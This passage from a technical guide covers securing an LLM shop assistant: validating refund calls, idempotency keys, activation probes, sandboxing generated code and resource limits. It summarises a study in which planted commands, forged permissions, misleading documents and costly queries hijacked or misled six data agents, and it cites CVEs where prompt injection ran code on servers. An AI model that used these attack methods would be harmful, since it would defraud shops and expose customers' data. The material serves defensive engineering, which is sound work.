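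The case for guard models is strongest here, because they check text that the answer model has to read. They are also easy to add to an existing assistant, and their alarms alert the shop to attacks. For refunds and other consequential actions, the case for structural defences is stronger, because they don't get weaker as an attacker tries more wordings, and most refund requests need only order data that code can process. Structural defences make an assistant less flexible, but this matters less in the shop, where customers make a few predictable kinds of request, than for an office assistant that has to follow instructions in its user's email.

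The shop can therefore use code to decide refunds and a guard to check notes that a model must summarise. It can also give the model fewer notes. The `support_notes` table currently mixes contact-form messages with staff remarks, so the software can't identify which are trustworthy. If the shop adds a column for the author's role, filled in by the login system, it can give the answer model only the remarks that staff entered. These could still include text pasted from a customer's email, so they should go through the guard as well.

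## Checking function calls before they run

The action model can request the wrong refund even when its input contains no hostile text. It may misread the query results, fill in a missing number with a guess, or send the same request twice. Unlike a wrong query, which usually produces a wrong answer, a wrong function call can pay out money.

### From text to action

The developer describes each function to the action model by its name, purpose and arguments. The refund function has two required arguments: `order_id`, a whole number, and `amount`, a number of dollars. To request a refund, the model returns text like this:

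```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 103, "amount": 60.00}}
```

The executor parses the text, looks up `refund` in its list of functions, and passes the two values to that function, which sends a request to the payment provider. Nothing irreversible happens before that request goes out, so the executor can run all its checks first.

| Error | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented function | `cancel_order` instead of `refund`, or `reverse_payment`, which doesn't exist |
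| Missing argument | A refund for order 103 with no amount |
| Wrong type | "sixty dollars" where the amount must be a number |
| Plausible but wrong value | `refund(order 102, $60)` |
| Wrong order of calls | Emailing the customer that the refund has gone through, then requesting it |
| Call made before its inputs are known | A refund with a guessed order number, before the query has returned |
| Repeated call | `refund(order 103, $60)` twice |

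The executor can detect an invented function, a missing argument or a wrong type from the call alone. A call that has a wrong value or repeats an earlier call looks correct on its own, so the executor has to compare it with the shop's data or with earlier calls.

### Where models go wrong now

Format errors are now rare in strong models. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, audited seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% of the models' failed calls broke the function's definition. The rest were correctly formed but contained a wrong value.

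Their benchmark, ParamBench, has 1,022 test cases based on 81 functions for managing cloud networks. The model is told which function to use and only has to fill in the arguments. Yu and colleagues identify three reasons this is hard. Arguments can be lists inside objects inside other lists. Some are required only when another argument has a certain value, and often only the written description explains this. Others have to come from the output of an earlier call, which may have dozens of fields. The shop's refund has only the last difficulty, because the order number comes from a query result.

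Frontier models got fewer than half of the calls in this field completely right. That figure may understate their accuracy, because a call counts as wrong if a single argument differs from the reference. Many of the reference calls also came from an automatic generator and passed only structural checks, so some may be wrong, as some gold queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks are.

Wrong values were also the most common error in a study from Apple. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (*Agent Seer*, 2026) gave a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, seven real sets of function definitions, including those for Slack and the version-control program Git. The model wrote 337 scenarios, each with a user's request and the calls that would fulfil it. A second model scored the calls in 391 records.

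| What the second model scored | Records with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Whether a function was needed | 98% |
| Choice of function | 77% |
| Order of calls (181 records with several calls) | 71% |
| Arguments | 42% |

The worst fault in the arguments was an inaccurate value in 223 records and a wrong type in 31. Only 3 of 893 calls used a function missing from the definitions. All three were real Git commands, so they probably came from the model's training data. The study used one small model to write the calls, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger models. The ranking of the faults is more reliable, because wrong values were also the most common fault when the judge came from another company's model family.

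In tasks with many steps, models can also call functions at the wrong time. For *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generated artificial functions with random names such as `func_yep`. Each function turns certain input values into one output value, and the model must work out which functions to call, and in what order, to find a target value. GPT-5 succeeded in 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions and 15.0% of those that needed twenty.

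The researchers' executor classified every failed call by checking four things in turn: whether the function existed, whether the number of arguments was right, whether the model had already obtained the values it used, and whether those values were correct. In all seven models, the most common failure was using a value the model had not yet obtained, which accounted for 66.8% to 81.3% of failed calls. Wrong values accounted for most of the rest. Six of the models never called a function that did not exist.

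The test is harsher than most real systems because its functions return a random number instead of an error message when they receive a wrong input. One early mistake can therefore cause a series of failed calls. Still, making every function return a list of all the values found so far along with its own result raised GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks from 62.5% to 81.3%, though two other models gained little or did slightly worse. The shop could copy this simple fix by having the executor add "duplicate order: 103, total: $60" to each later prompt.

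A pipeline can produce a good final result even if some of its calls were wrong. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and found at least one hallucinated call, meaning one that doesn't fit the actual environment, in 43.9% of them. Among the runs that solved their task, 32.3% contained such a call. A coding agent can often try again after a bad call, but the shop can't easily take back a refund.

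### What a strict output format can fix

Many model providers offer constrained decoding, the method described earlier for keeping forbidden columns out of queries. It also ensures that a finished function call fits the function's definition.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five small models and 14 tasks. All outputs fitted the required definition with constrained decoding, compared with 78.6% to 100% without it, depending on the model. Two models had been writing prices as text, such as "$4.98", and the constraint made them write correct numbers instead.

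Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search. Its output was still valid because the definition required at least one call. Another model made both calls under the constraint, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

A format constraint cannot fix function calls that are already well formed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for models whose calls were already well formed, the constraint changed accuracy on a standard function-calling benchmark by 0.0 percentage points. Correctly formatted output can also contain wrong values when models copy facts from documents into a fixed format. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on this in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. Nearly all the output fitted the format, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source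 was text.

A strict format can also replace a visible error with a hidden one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports that models tend to invent a missing value instead of asking for it. Suppose a customer writes "refund my order" without saying which one. If the model leaves out the order number, the call is invalid and the executor rejects it. If the format forces the model to write a number, it has to guess. The developer should therefore provide an `ask_customer` function, so that the model has a valid alternative to guessing.

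### Checking the refund

The call `refund(order 102, $60)` refunds the wrong order, but it is hard to catch because the function exists, the types are right, the order belongs to customer 5, and the order cost $60. The customer receives the right amount, but the shop's records now show a refund for the order the customer meant to keep, and the duplicate, order 103, is still unrefunded. A second request could then pay out another $60.

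The first check is schema validation, which compares the call with the function's definition. It rejects `reverse_payment` and "sixty dollars" but accepts order 102.

Next, the executor compares the order number with the query's result. The query for this request returned orders 101, 102 and 103, so order 102 passes. Any number not on this list must be a mistake or an invention. If the query hasn't returned yet, the list is empty and the executor rejects every refund, which stops a call made too early. The executor can also put the list into the function's definition so that constrained decoding rules out all other numbers.

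A query that is too broad could put other people's orders on the list, so the executor separately checks that the order belongs to the customer, using the customer number from the login session.

The preconditions are the facts that must be true before this kind of refund is allowed: the order is a duplicate, and the shop hasn't refunded it yet. The shop's own code should decide what counts as a duplicate, without relying on support notes. Comparing the two orders isn't enough, since order 102 resembles order 103 just as much as the reverse. The code needs a rule, such as treating the later order as the copy, and can record the result in a column called `duplicate_of`. The executor can then check ownership and both preconditions in one statement:

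```sql
UPDATE orders SET refund_state = 'pending'
WHERE order_id = 102             -- from the model's call
  AND customer_id = 5            -- from the login session
  AND duplicate_of IS NOT NULL   -- set by the shop's code
  AND refund_state = 'none';
```

This statement changes no rows for order 102, so the executor stops, but it changes one row for order 103, so the refund can go ahead. If two requests for the same order arrive at the same moment, only one can change the row. The developer writes the statement, and it runs under a separate account that may update only `refund_state`, so the query model's account can stay read-only.

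The refund amount needs its own limit. Many payment systems count in cents, and a model that does the same would write 6000 for a $60 refund. If the function expects dollars, 6000 is a valid value, but a limit equal to the order's total would stop it. That limit doesn't stop an amount that is too low, such as $0.60, so it is better to have the executor look up the amount than take it from the model. A daily limit for each customer would reduce the loss if another check failed, and larger refunds could wait for a person's approval, which a later section covers.

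| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Invented function, missing argument, wrong type | Order 102 |
| Values from the query's result | Invented order number, call made before the query returns | Order 102 |
| Ownership | Another customer's order that an overbroad query returned | Order 102 |
| Preconditions | Order 102, or a second refund for order 103 | Wrong amount |
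| Amount ceiling | $6,000 for order 103 | $0.60 for order 103 |
| Key for repeated calls (explained below) | Second payment after a lost confirmation | Any error in the first call |

Other functions need their own preconditions. For example, the function that emails a confirmation should run only after the payment provider has confirmed the refund. None of these checks verifies that the customer wanted the refund. If customer 5 only asks whether order 103 is a duplicate and the model refunds it anyway, the call still passes every check.

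### Repeating a call safely

If the payment provider refunds the $60 but its confirmation gets lost, the executor detects only a timeout, and retrying the request could refund the customer twice.

Models often repeat a call in this situation. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with faulty functions. The functions timed out, lost arguments, changed their output format or contradicted each other, but every task remained solvable. The best model solved 51.3% of them. After the first failed call, models tried the same function again in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. A retry is often the right response to a timeout, so the shop should make retries harmless instead of forbidding them.

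The usual method is an *idempotency key*, a label that the executor sends with the request, such as `duplicate-refund-103`. The provider stores the label with the outcome. If the same label arrives again, the provider returns the stored outcome without paying a second time. The executor must build the label from the refund itself, because the provider would treat a new random label for each attempt as a new refund. The executor should handle the retry itself, because order 103 is already marked as pending and a new call from the model would fail the precondition. Providers may delete old labels, so the shop still needs its own record of past refunds.

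When the executor rejects a call, it should return the reason to the model. In a smaller experiment with 200 tasks and five models, Tian and colleagues gave a brief explanation of the fault to models that had failed. This raised the success rate by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, whereas ten extra rounds without an explanation raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. A message such as "order 102 is not marked as a duplicate" gives the model a good chance of correcting its mistake.

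The shop should limit corrections, though, because a model could otherwise try 101, 102 and 103 until a guess happened to satisfy the rules. It can allow one correction and then pass the request to staff. The executor should also give the same message for another customer's order as for an order that doesn't exist, so that nobody can use refund requests to find out which order numbers are real.

### Predicting bad calls from a model's activations

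Developers cannot write rules that catch every wrong value. If the action model summarises a complaint for staff and leaves out the important part, the text is still valid. Researchers have therefore tried to detect bad calls from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on activations from calls known to be right or wrong, so that it learns to distinguish right calls from wrong ones.

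Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues tried this at Amazon on three models, with tasks such as calculating loans and discounts (*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, 2026). The last column below, calculated from their data, gives the accuracy of approving every call.

| Model | Bad calls caught | Alarms that were right | Accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
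|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

For Qwen 7B, the detector was less accurate than simply accepting every call, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false. Asking the model three times and comparing the calls was much more accurate, at about 94% to 95% for all three models, and almost every alarm was right. This method still missed more than half of Qwen's bad calls, and it requires more computation, whereas a probe adds almost none.

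In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 750 function-calling tasks each and trained probes for those that were accurate enough. Probes worked better on larger models and on activations from the middle and later layers. But probes set to catch 90% of bad calls also flagged about 34% of correct calls from models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% from models with about 8 billion. If 100 of the shop's 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe at the 34% rate would catch 90 of them and also stop 306 of the 900 correct calls.

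Probes are also less reliable on unfamiliar data. A common measure is the probability that a probe gives a random bad call a higher risk score than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. Yu and colleagues' probe scored 98.6% on data like its training data but lower on other data. When Yeats and colleagues trained probes to recognise wrong values in one dataset and tested them on another, the best scores were about 70% to 75%.

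Attacks can make probes less reliable. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary tasks and tested them on three models under attack. In the worst case the probe scored 43.1%, worse than guessing, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token scored 75.8%. The shop shouldn't rely on a probe to stop a hostile customer.

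Probes may be more useful for choosing between several versions of a call. Yu and colleagues had a model write several candidates and used the probe to pick one, which raised the share of fully correct calls by more than 4 percentage points on average. A mistaken score then leads to a poorer choice but doesn't block a customer's request. Either use requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial providers don't give. A shop without that access can still ask the model several times and compare the answers.

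### Narrow functions and general ones

The developer can also prevent errors by leaving fewer decisions to the model. The shop could offer any of these functions:

| Function | What the model decides | What schema validation can reject |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql(text)` | The whole statement | Almost nothing, since `DROP TABLE orders` is valid text |
| `refund(order_id, amount)` | The order and the amount | Missing arguments and wrong types |
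| `refund_duplicate(order_id)` | The order | A missing or malformed order number |
| `refund_my_duplicate()` | Only whether to call it | Any argument at all |

With the last function, the model can't choose order 102, because the executor finds the duplicate and looks up the amount. Checks are also easier to write for narrow functions, since each has one purpose and a short list of preconditions. To check `run_sql` as thoroughly, the executor would have to work out what any possible SQL statement does.

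Karumuri and colleagues' results give some support for giving functions fewer arguments. Across 222 functions, those with more arguments tended to have lower scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). The Git functions averaged 11.2 arguments and had the lowest score of the seven sets. Seven of the Git functions shared an argument called `ref`, which meant something different in each.

Narrow functions also have drawbacks. Someone has to write, test and maintain each one, and the model has to choose from a longer list. In Maekawa and colleagues' tests, every model succeeded less often when given unneeded functions whose inputs matched the outputs of the needed ones. A shop with `refund_duplicate`, `refund_damaged` and `refund_late` would have a similar problem. Vercel's experience of removing tools from its text-to-SQL agent also suggests keeping the list short. Karumuri and colleagues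 found no such penalty for larger sets, but they tested only seven sets, which is too few to settle the question.

The shop can avoid most of this conflict by offering the model only the functions that the current step needs. It can also let the model write its own SQL only to read data, where row-level security limits the harm, and use narrow functions for anything that pays out money or changes an order. Unusual requests will then take longer. For example, if customer 5 wants to return one of the two products in order 101, the assistant has to pass the request to staff until someone writes a function for it.

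## Isolating generated code and capping its use of resources

Narrow functions can't cover every request. If customer 5 wants a chart of their monthly coffee spending, either the shop needs a function for that chart or the action model must write a short Python program to draw it. Generated code is more flexible than a function call but much harder to check, because it can do anything the language allows, including reading files, opening network connections, starting other programs and running forever.

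No filter can reliably predict what a program will do. The executor can reject code that imports a network library, but Python has many indirect ways to call the same functions. The main protection is therefore to limit what the program can access while it runs. This also helps against mistakes, such as a program that loads too much data into memory.

### Libraries that ran generated code unprotected

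Several tools for asking questions about data have run model-written code with the application's own permissions. PandasAI, a Python library that answers questions about tables, is an early example. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the library treated whatever code the model produced as safe. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA bypassed its import restrictions and lists of permitted code, and could then run any Python code. The library's maker responded by adding new security settings and a separate sandbox.

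Similar flaws appeared in 2026. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, has a component that answers questions about spreadsheet files. According to *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Langflow's developers had permanently switched on an option that permits dangerous code, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on the server. Flowise, a competing tool, ran generated Python without a proper sandbox in two components, one for spreadsheet files (MITRE's *CVE-2026-41264*) and one for the online database service Airtable (NVD's *CVE-2026-41265 Detail*). An attacker could exploit either component just by sending a chat message, without logging in.

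Filters inside the same process have also failed. The framework Langroid added one after an earlier flaw, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* reports a way around it. Agenta, a platform for evaluating language-model applications, ran its users' code in a restricted form of Python but listed the numerical package `numpy` as safe. Users could escape the restrictions through `numpy`, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27952 Detail*. All these records show that the flaws existed, but they don't show whether anyone exploited them against a real company. The developers have released fixes, but teams running older versions still have to update.

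### Where the program can run

The operating system's kernel controls files, memory and the network, and programs request access to them through *system calls*. The main ways of running generated code differ in how much of the host machine's kernel the code can use.

The simplest method is to run the generated code inside the application's own process. Nothing isolates the code there, so it can reach the application's memory, files and passwords without first escaping a sandbox.

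A container gives the program its own restricted view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel, so one suitable kernel flaw can be enough for it to escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on the same machine. They counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over 24 months, only some of which a program in a container could use. The software that starts most containers, runc, had four flaws of its own, all of which allowed escape. Configuration can also weaken isolation. Daytona, the container product in the comparison, ran containers in a privileged mode that disabled several kernel protections, which users couldn't restore without editing the product's source code.

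gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published gVisor flaws in the same 24 months, none of which allowed an escape. The disadvantage is compatibility, since a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rewritten.

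Firecracker runs the program in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps that machine separate from the host. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services, and the sandbox providers E2B and Vercel use it for AI agents. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in Firecracker or the host to escape. Two Firecracker flaws became public in 2026. One let an attacker overwrite files on the host, and the other could corrupt Firecracker's memory. Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no published attack that used either flaw to take full control of a host.

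Even a well-designed sandbox needs updates. Arrakis, another product in their comparison, uses a different virtual-machine engine. Its developers hadn't updated the engine for at least 471 days, so it lacked the fixes for two serious flaws. Before choosing a sandbox product, the shop should check how quickly the vendor passes on such fixes.

WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime executes in its own confined memory. A WebAssembly program can't open a file or read the clock unless the host supplies a function for it. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes the standard set of these functions. A program can escape only through a flaw in the runtime or a host function that is too powerful. The second problem affected Flowise, which ran Python in WebAssembly but left open a bridge to the surrounding server process. An attacker could use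 the bridge to run commands on the host, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-69264 Detail*.

| Method | Shared with the host | What an escape needs | Typical start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application's own process | Everything the application can reach | Nothing | Almost none |
| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | A limited set of system calls | A flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel | 0.68 s |
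| Firecracker | Hardware, and a few system calls made by Firecracker | A flaw in Firecracker or the host's virtualisation | 0.03–0.15 s for the machine alone, 2.4 s for a full container |
| WebAssembly | Usually the runtime's process, plus any functions the host supplies | A flaw in the runtime or an unsafe host function | 0.006 s for an empty function, about 0.15 s for heavier code |

### Why start-up times vary so much

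The times in the table come from different tests, and the two Firecracker figures measure different things. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) timed an empty function, which took 5.6 milliseconds to start in WebAssembly, 30.1 in a Firecracker machine configured in advance and 94.1 in one started from scratch. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) measured more than 150 milliseconds for a fresh Firecracker machine. The 2.4 seconds come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which timed the start of a complete container, as it also did for Docker and gVisor. Its ranking should be read with some caution because the paper presents a competing product.

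For data analysis, loading packages often takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages that weren't yet on the machine. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. With an image already on the machine, importing one package from disk took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds, depending on the package and whether its code was already compiled. Restoring a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the sandbox's memory with the package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

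A snapshot helps only if it contains the packages the code needs. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first step. The shop's packages are easier to choose, because a short list for tables and charts covers what customers are likely to ask for. Its developer should take the snapshot before any customer's data enters the sandbox, or every later customer's sandbox would start with a copy of that data.

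The shop should run strangers' code in gVisor or a small virtual machine rather than let it share the host's kernel. Sharing the kernel would save only a few tenths of a second, and the pipeline's model calls already take seconds. WebAssembly would also work if the packages run in it and the developer keeps the list of host functions short.

### What a sandboxed program can still reach

A hostile program doesn't have to escape the sandbox if the sandbox already contains what an attacker wants. Suppose the shop runs generated code in Firecracker but gives the code the merchant key so that it can issue refunds. A hostile program can then refund any order, even though the virtual machine is working as designed. If the program also has the shared database password, it can read every customer's data.

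With open network access, the program can do similar damage by sending the rows it is analysing to an outside address, or by contacting internal services that trust any request from the shop's own network. gVisor's *Security Model* says that sandboxed programs can make network connections, and warns that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

For the coffee chart, the executor can run the query under customer 5's permissions, copy the rows into the sandbox as a file, and collect the finished chart, so the program needs no password, key or network connection. If a program has to request a refund, it can send the order number to the executor over a single local channel. The executor keeps the merchant key outside the sandbox and applies the checks from the previous section. The executor should also create a new sandbox for each request and delete it afterwards, so that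 customer 6's program can't find customer 5's files.

### Attacks on six data agents

In a June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested how much damage attacks can do when agents both query databases and run code. The targets were four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. The attacker was either an outsider who supplied data or an insider who typed questions, and could not change the models, the agents' code or the database software.

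The researchers defined 14 attack techniques with three goals:

| Goal | Classes of attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack the agent | Planted commands, forged permissions, long sessions that crowd out the rules, combinations of permitted queries | Any unauthorised effect |
| Mislead the user | False facts in the data, or documents that contradict the database | A figure within 10% of the attacker's target |
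| Drain resources | Very expensive queries and searches that never settle | More than five times the tokens or time of a harmless request |

A language model created 25 test inputs for each technique by adapting each of five templates to five databases. This produced 350 inputs in total, and 3,075 tests across all the systems and models.

No system blocked every attack. DB-GPT was the only open-source agent whose container kept every attack off the host. In 11.3% of its 150 hijacking tests, the attack affected only the container. Attacks on the other three agents reached the host, the network or files outside the permitted workspace in 2.7%, 4.7% and 9.3% of tests. Some of these attacks could leave a scheduled job that kept repeating the attacker's action. DataInterpreter had the 9.3% rate, the highest of the three, even though most attacks on it had no effect because it often failed to connect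 to the database.

The container limited how far the attacks spread, but it didn't make them rarer. Hijacking tests on DB-GPT caused at least one unauthorised effect 40.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% to 36.7% for the other open-source agents. Most of these effects stayed within the reply or the session, where a container offers no protection.

The commercial services resisted hijacking much better. Wang and colleagues report success rates equivalent to 1 of 150 attempts on Databricks and 18 of 125 on BigQuery. Databricks often cited a security or product policy when it refused, and the researchers suggest keeping such rules in the prompt throughout a session. But neither service did well against misleading data. The table averages the success rates of the techniques tested on each system.

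| System | Misleading attacks that succeeded | Draining attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery | 60% | 9% |

The most effective misleading attacks used documents that conflicted with other evidence, such as a planted file with a false rule for calculating revenue. They succeeded in 80% to 88% of tests on the commercial services. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the agent runs harmless code that is based on a false premise. The shop can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which source takes precedence. For example, its own definition of spending could always override the one in an uploaded file.

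Some of the commercial figures are hard to compare with the others. BigQuery's agent supports only SQL, so the researchers left out three techniques. They also gave it the misleading documents as plain text, bypassing the service's usual step of extracting text from files. They couldn't see either service's token counts or execution traces, which their definition of a successful draining attack depends on.

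### The same agent with four base models

To find out how much depended on the model, Wang and colleagues ran all 350 inputs on DB-GPT with four different ones. These are the average success rates:

| Model | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 23% | 16% | 8% |

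The researchers conclude that changing the model shifts the risk without removing it. This is right for individual techniques, since planted SQL worked in 48% of tests with GPT-5.2, twice as often as with DeepSeek. But the conclusion understates the improvement, because the overall attack success rate fell from 36% to 17% or 18% with each of the other three models. Newer models may well do better again, but the researchers fixed their test inputs in advance, so these rates don't cover attackers who adapt.

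### How one query can occupy a database

A query can use enormous resources without breaking any access rule. In one of the draining tests, LAMBDA joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a condition to match them. The database had to form every possible pair:

13.8 million × 13.8 million ≈ 190 trillion pairs.

At a billion pairs a second, this would take about 53 hours. LAMBDA could not cancel a query once it started, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Eight of the 25 tests of this technique ran past the study's 30-minute limit.

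A question asked in good faith can have the same effect. If one of the shop's analysts asks the assistant to compare each of a million customers with every similar customer, the query may have to examine about 500 billion pairs. The query model's input includes the names of the tables but usually not their sizes, so the model has little basis for choosing a method that takes less computation.

An agent can also waste resources through many small steps. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wants a defect rate calculated in both SQL and Python. For 37 defects in 1,000 items, Python returns 0.037, but some databases drop the fraction when dividing whole numbers and return 0. An agent that doesn't recognise the cause may keep rerunning both calculations to make them agree.

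Row-level security protects the shop from some of this. If a query for customer 5 joins the orders table to itself, the result has only nine pairs, because the query can see only that customer's three orders. But a query can generate millions of rows without reading a table, and a database without an index on the customer number may have to scan every order to find those three. The shop therefore needs resource limits for customers as well as analysts.

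### Timeouts and cancellation

The most useful single limit is a statement timeout, which makes the database stop any query that runs too long. In PostgreSQL, the executor can add it to the transaction that already sets the customer number:

```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '5';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '5s';
-- the generated query runs here
COMMIT;
```

The executor should set the timeout before every query, because a generated query that gets past the ban on `set_config` could otherwise turn the timeout off for the next one. Each request also needs an overall deadline, since ten queries of 4.9 seconds each would stay under a five-second limit but occupy the database for 49 seconds in total. A timeout doesn't limit memory or disk space. A large sort can write many gigabytes of temporary files in a few seconds, so PostgreSQL has a separate setting to cap their size.

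The executor may need to stop a query early, for instance because the customer has closed the chat. Closing the connection may not be enough. By default, PostgreSQL may not detect that the client has gone until it tries to send a result, so a long calculation can continue until then. The executor should send an explicit cancel request over another connection.

LAMBDA's database engine ran inside the same process as the generated code, so the stuck query blocked everything else in that process. A supervisor outside the sandbox can stop such a query by destroying the whole sandbox. But if the database runs on another server, destroying the sandbox doesn't stop the query, so the executor also has to cancel it.

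Generated programs need their own caps on processor time, memory, disk space and the number of processes, and the sandbox may not set them. gVisor relies on the host's limits to prevent resource exhaustion. The version of Daytona that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined had settings for processor, memory and storage but none for the number of processes, so a program could keep starting copies of itself.

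### Limits on rows and bytes

The executor can also stop reading after a set number of rows, such as 1,000. It needs a limit on bytes too, because 1,000 support notes of 100 kilobytes each total 100 megabytes. These caps keep a large result from filling the executor's memory or the next model's prompt.

Row caps do much less to limit the database's work. A query that counts all 190 trillion pairs returns only one row, so a row cap doesn't stop the database from counting them all. Sorting has a similar problem, because the database usually has to examine every matching row before it can return the first one.

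A cap can also cause a silent error. If an analyst asks for total sales and the query returns individual orders, the executor may cut the list at 1,000 rows, and a later program will add up only those. The executor should mark the result as incomplete and have the query model write SQL that calculates the total.

### How cost estimates mislead

The executor can use the `EXPLAIN` command, described earlier, to reject a join without a condition before it runs. For other queries, the command's estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

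Suppose two tables have a million rows each, and the query matches them on a column with 100,000 different values. If the values are evenly spread, each appears ten times in each table and produces 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, which makes 10 million pairs in total. Now suppose that 100,000 rows in each table contain the placeholder "unknown". Those rows alone produce

100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion pairs.

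Wang and colleagues warn that even a few skewed values in a shared column can increase the resources a query uses by orders of magnitude. PostgreSQL keeps statistics on common values and may predict this increase, but only if the statistics are up to date. Someone who can add data may create a cluster of repeated values after the last update.

Related conditions also cause errors. If 1% of customers live in Lyon and 10% live in France, a database that treats the two conditions as independent estimates that 0.1% of customers satisfy both. The real share is 1%, ten times the estimate. Estimates can also miss a function's running time entirely. PostgreSQL gives a tiny estimate even for the eleven-day `pg_sleep` call mentioned earlier.

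Estimates can also be too high, causing the executor to reject a legitimate question. PostgreSQL expresses its estimates in arbitrary units that don't convert reliably into seconds. The shop should use them to reject only extreme cases and rely on the timeout for everything else. It can choose the threshold by recording estimates and actual running times for a few weeks of ordinary questions.

### Budgets for tokens and steps

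A database timeout doesn't stop an agent that keeps asking cheap questions. In the attack study, requests that led the agent into broad, unproductive searches succeeded in 76% of tests on Databricks and 68% on DeepAnalyze. Token costs rise quickly in such a search, because an agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the twentieth, for a total of

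5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens.

The executor should count tokens, model calls and queries for each request and stop when any of them reaches its limit. A prompt instruction to use few resources isn't enough, because the model may still take extra steps. The shop's fixed chain of three calls uses fewer resources than an open-ended agent, but retries, voting and model-based checks add calls, so it still needs a cap. A daily limit for each customer stops someone from sending hundreds of requests that each stay just under the per-request cap.

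If the budget runs out, the assistant should tell the customer that it couldn't finish, or pass the request to staff. If it presented a partial search as a complete answer, the limit would become another source of errors that go unnoticed.

### A separate copy for reading

Even with timeouts, many five-second queries at once can slow the shop's checkout. A *read replica* is a second database server that continuously copies changes from the main one and answers only read requests. If the assistant's queries go to the replica, they compete with each other for resources but not with checkout. The executor should also limit how many queries each customer can run at once, so that one person can't use up the replica's capacity.

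The replica is usually slightly behind the main database, so a customer who asks about an order they have just placed may hear that it doesn't exist. Long queries on the replica can make the delay worse, because when incoming changes conflict with a query, PostgreSQL has to either cancel the query or postpone the changes.

A few seconds' delay makes no difference when totaling last quarter's spending, but it could cause the shop to pay a refund twice, because the replica might still list order 103 as unrefunded just after the shop has paid. The `UPDATE` statement that checks and reserves a refund must therefore run on the main database, with its own short timeout.

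## Passing results between models and drafting the answer

The customer sees only the answer model's reply, which can be wrong even if every query finishes within its limits. The models that handle a result before it reaches the customer can misread it, drop part of it or add something the database never returned.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the query model is right for 95% of requests. Given a correct query result, the action model is right 97% of the time, and given correct input from both, the answer model is right 98% of the time. The share of requests in which all three are right is

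0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 90.3%.

Almost one request in ten contains an error, although no stage fails more than one time in twenty.

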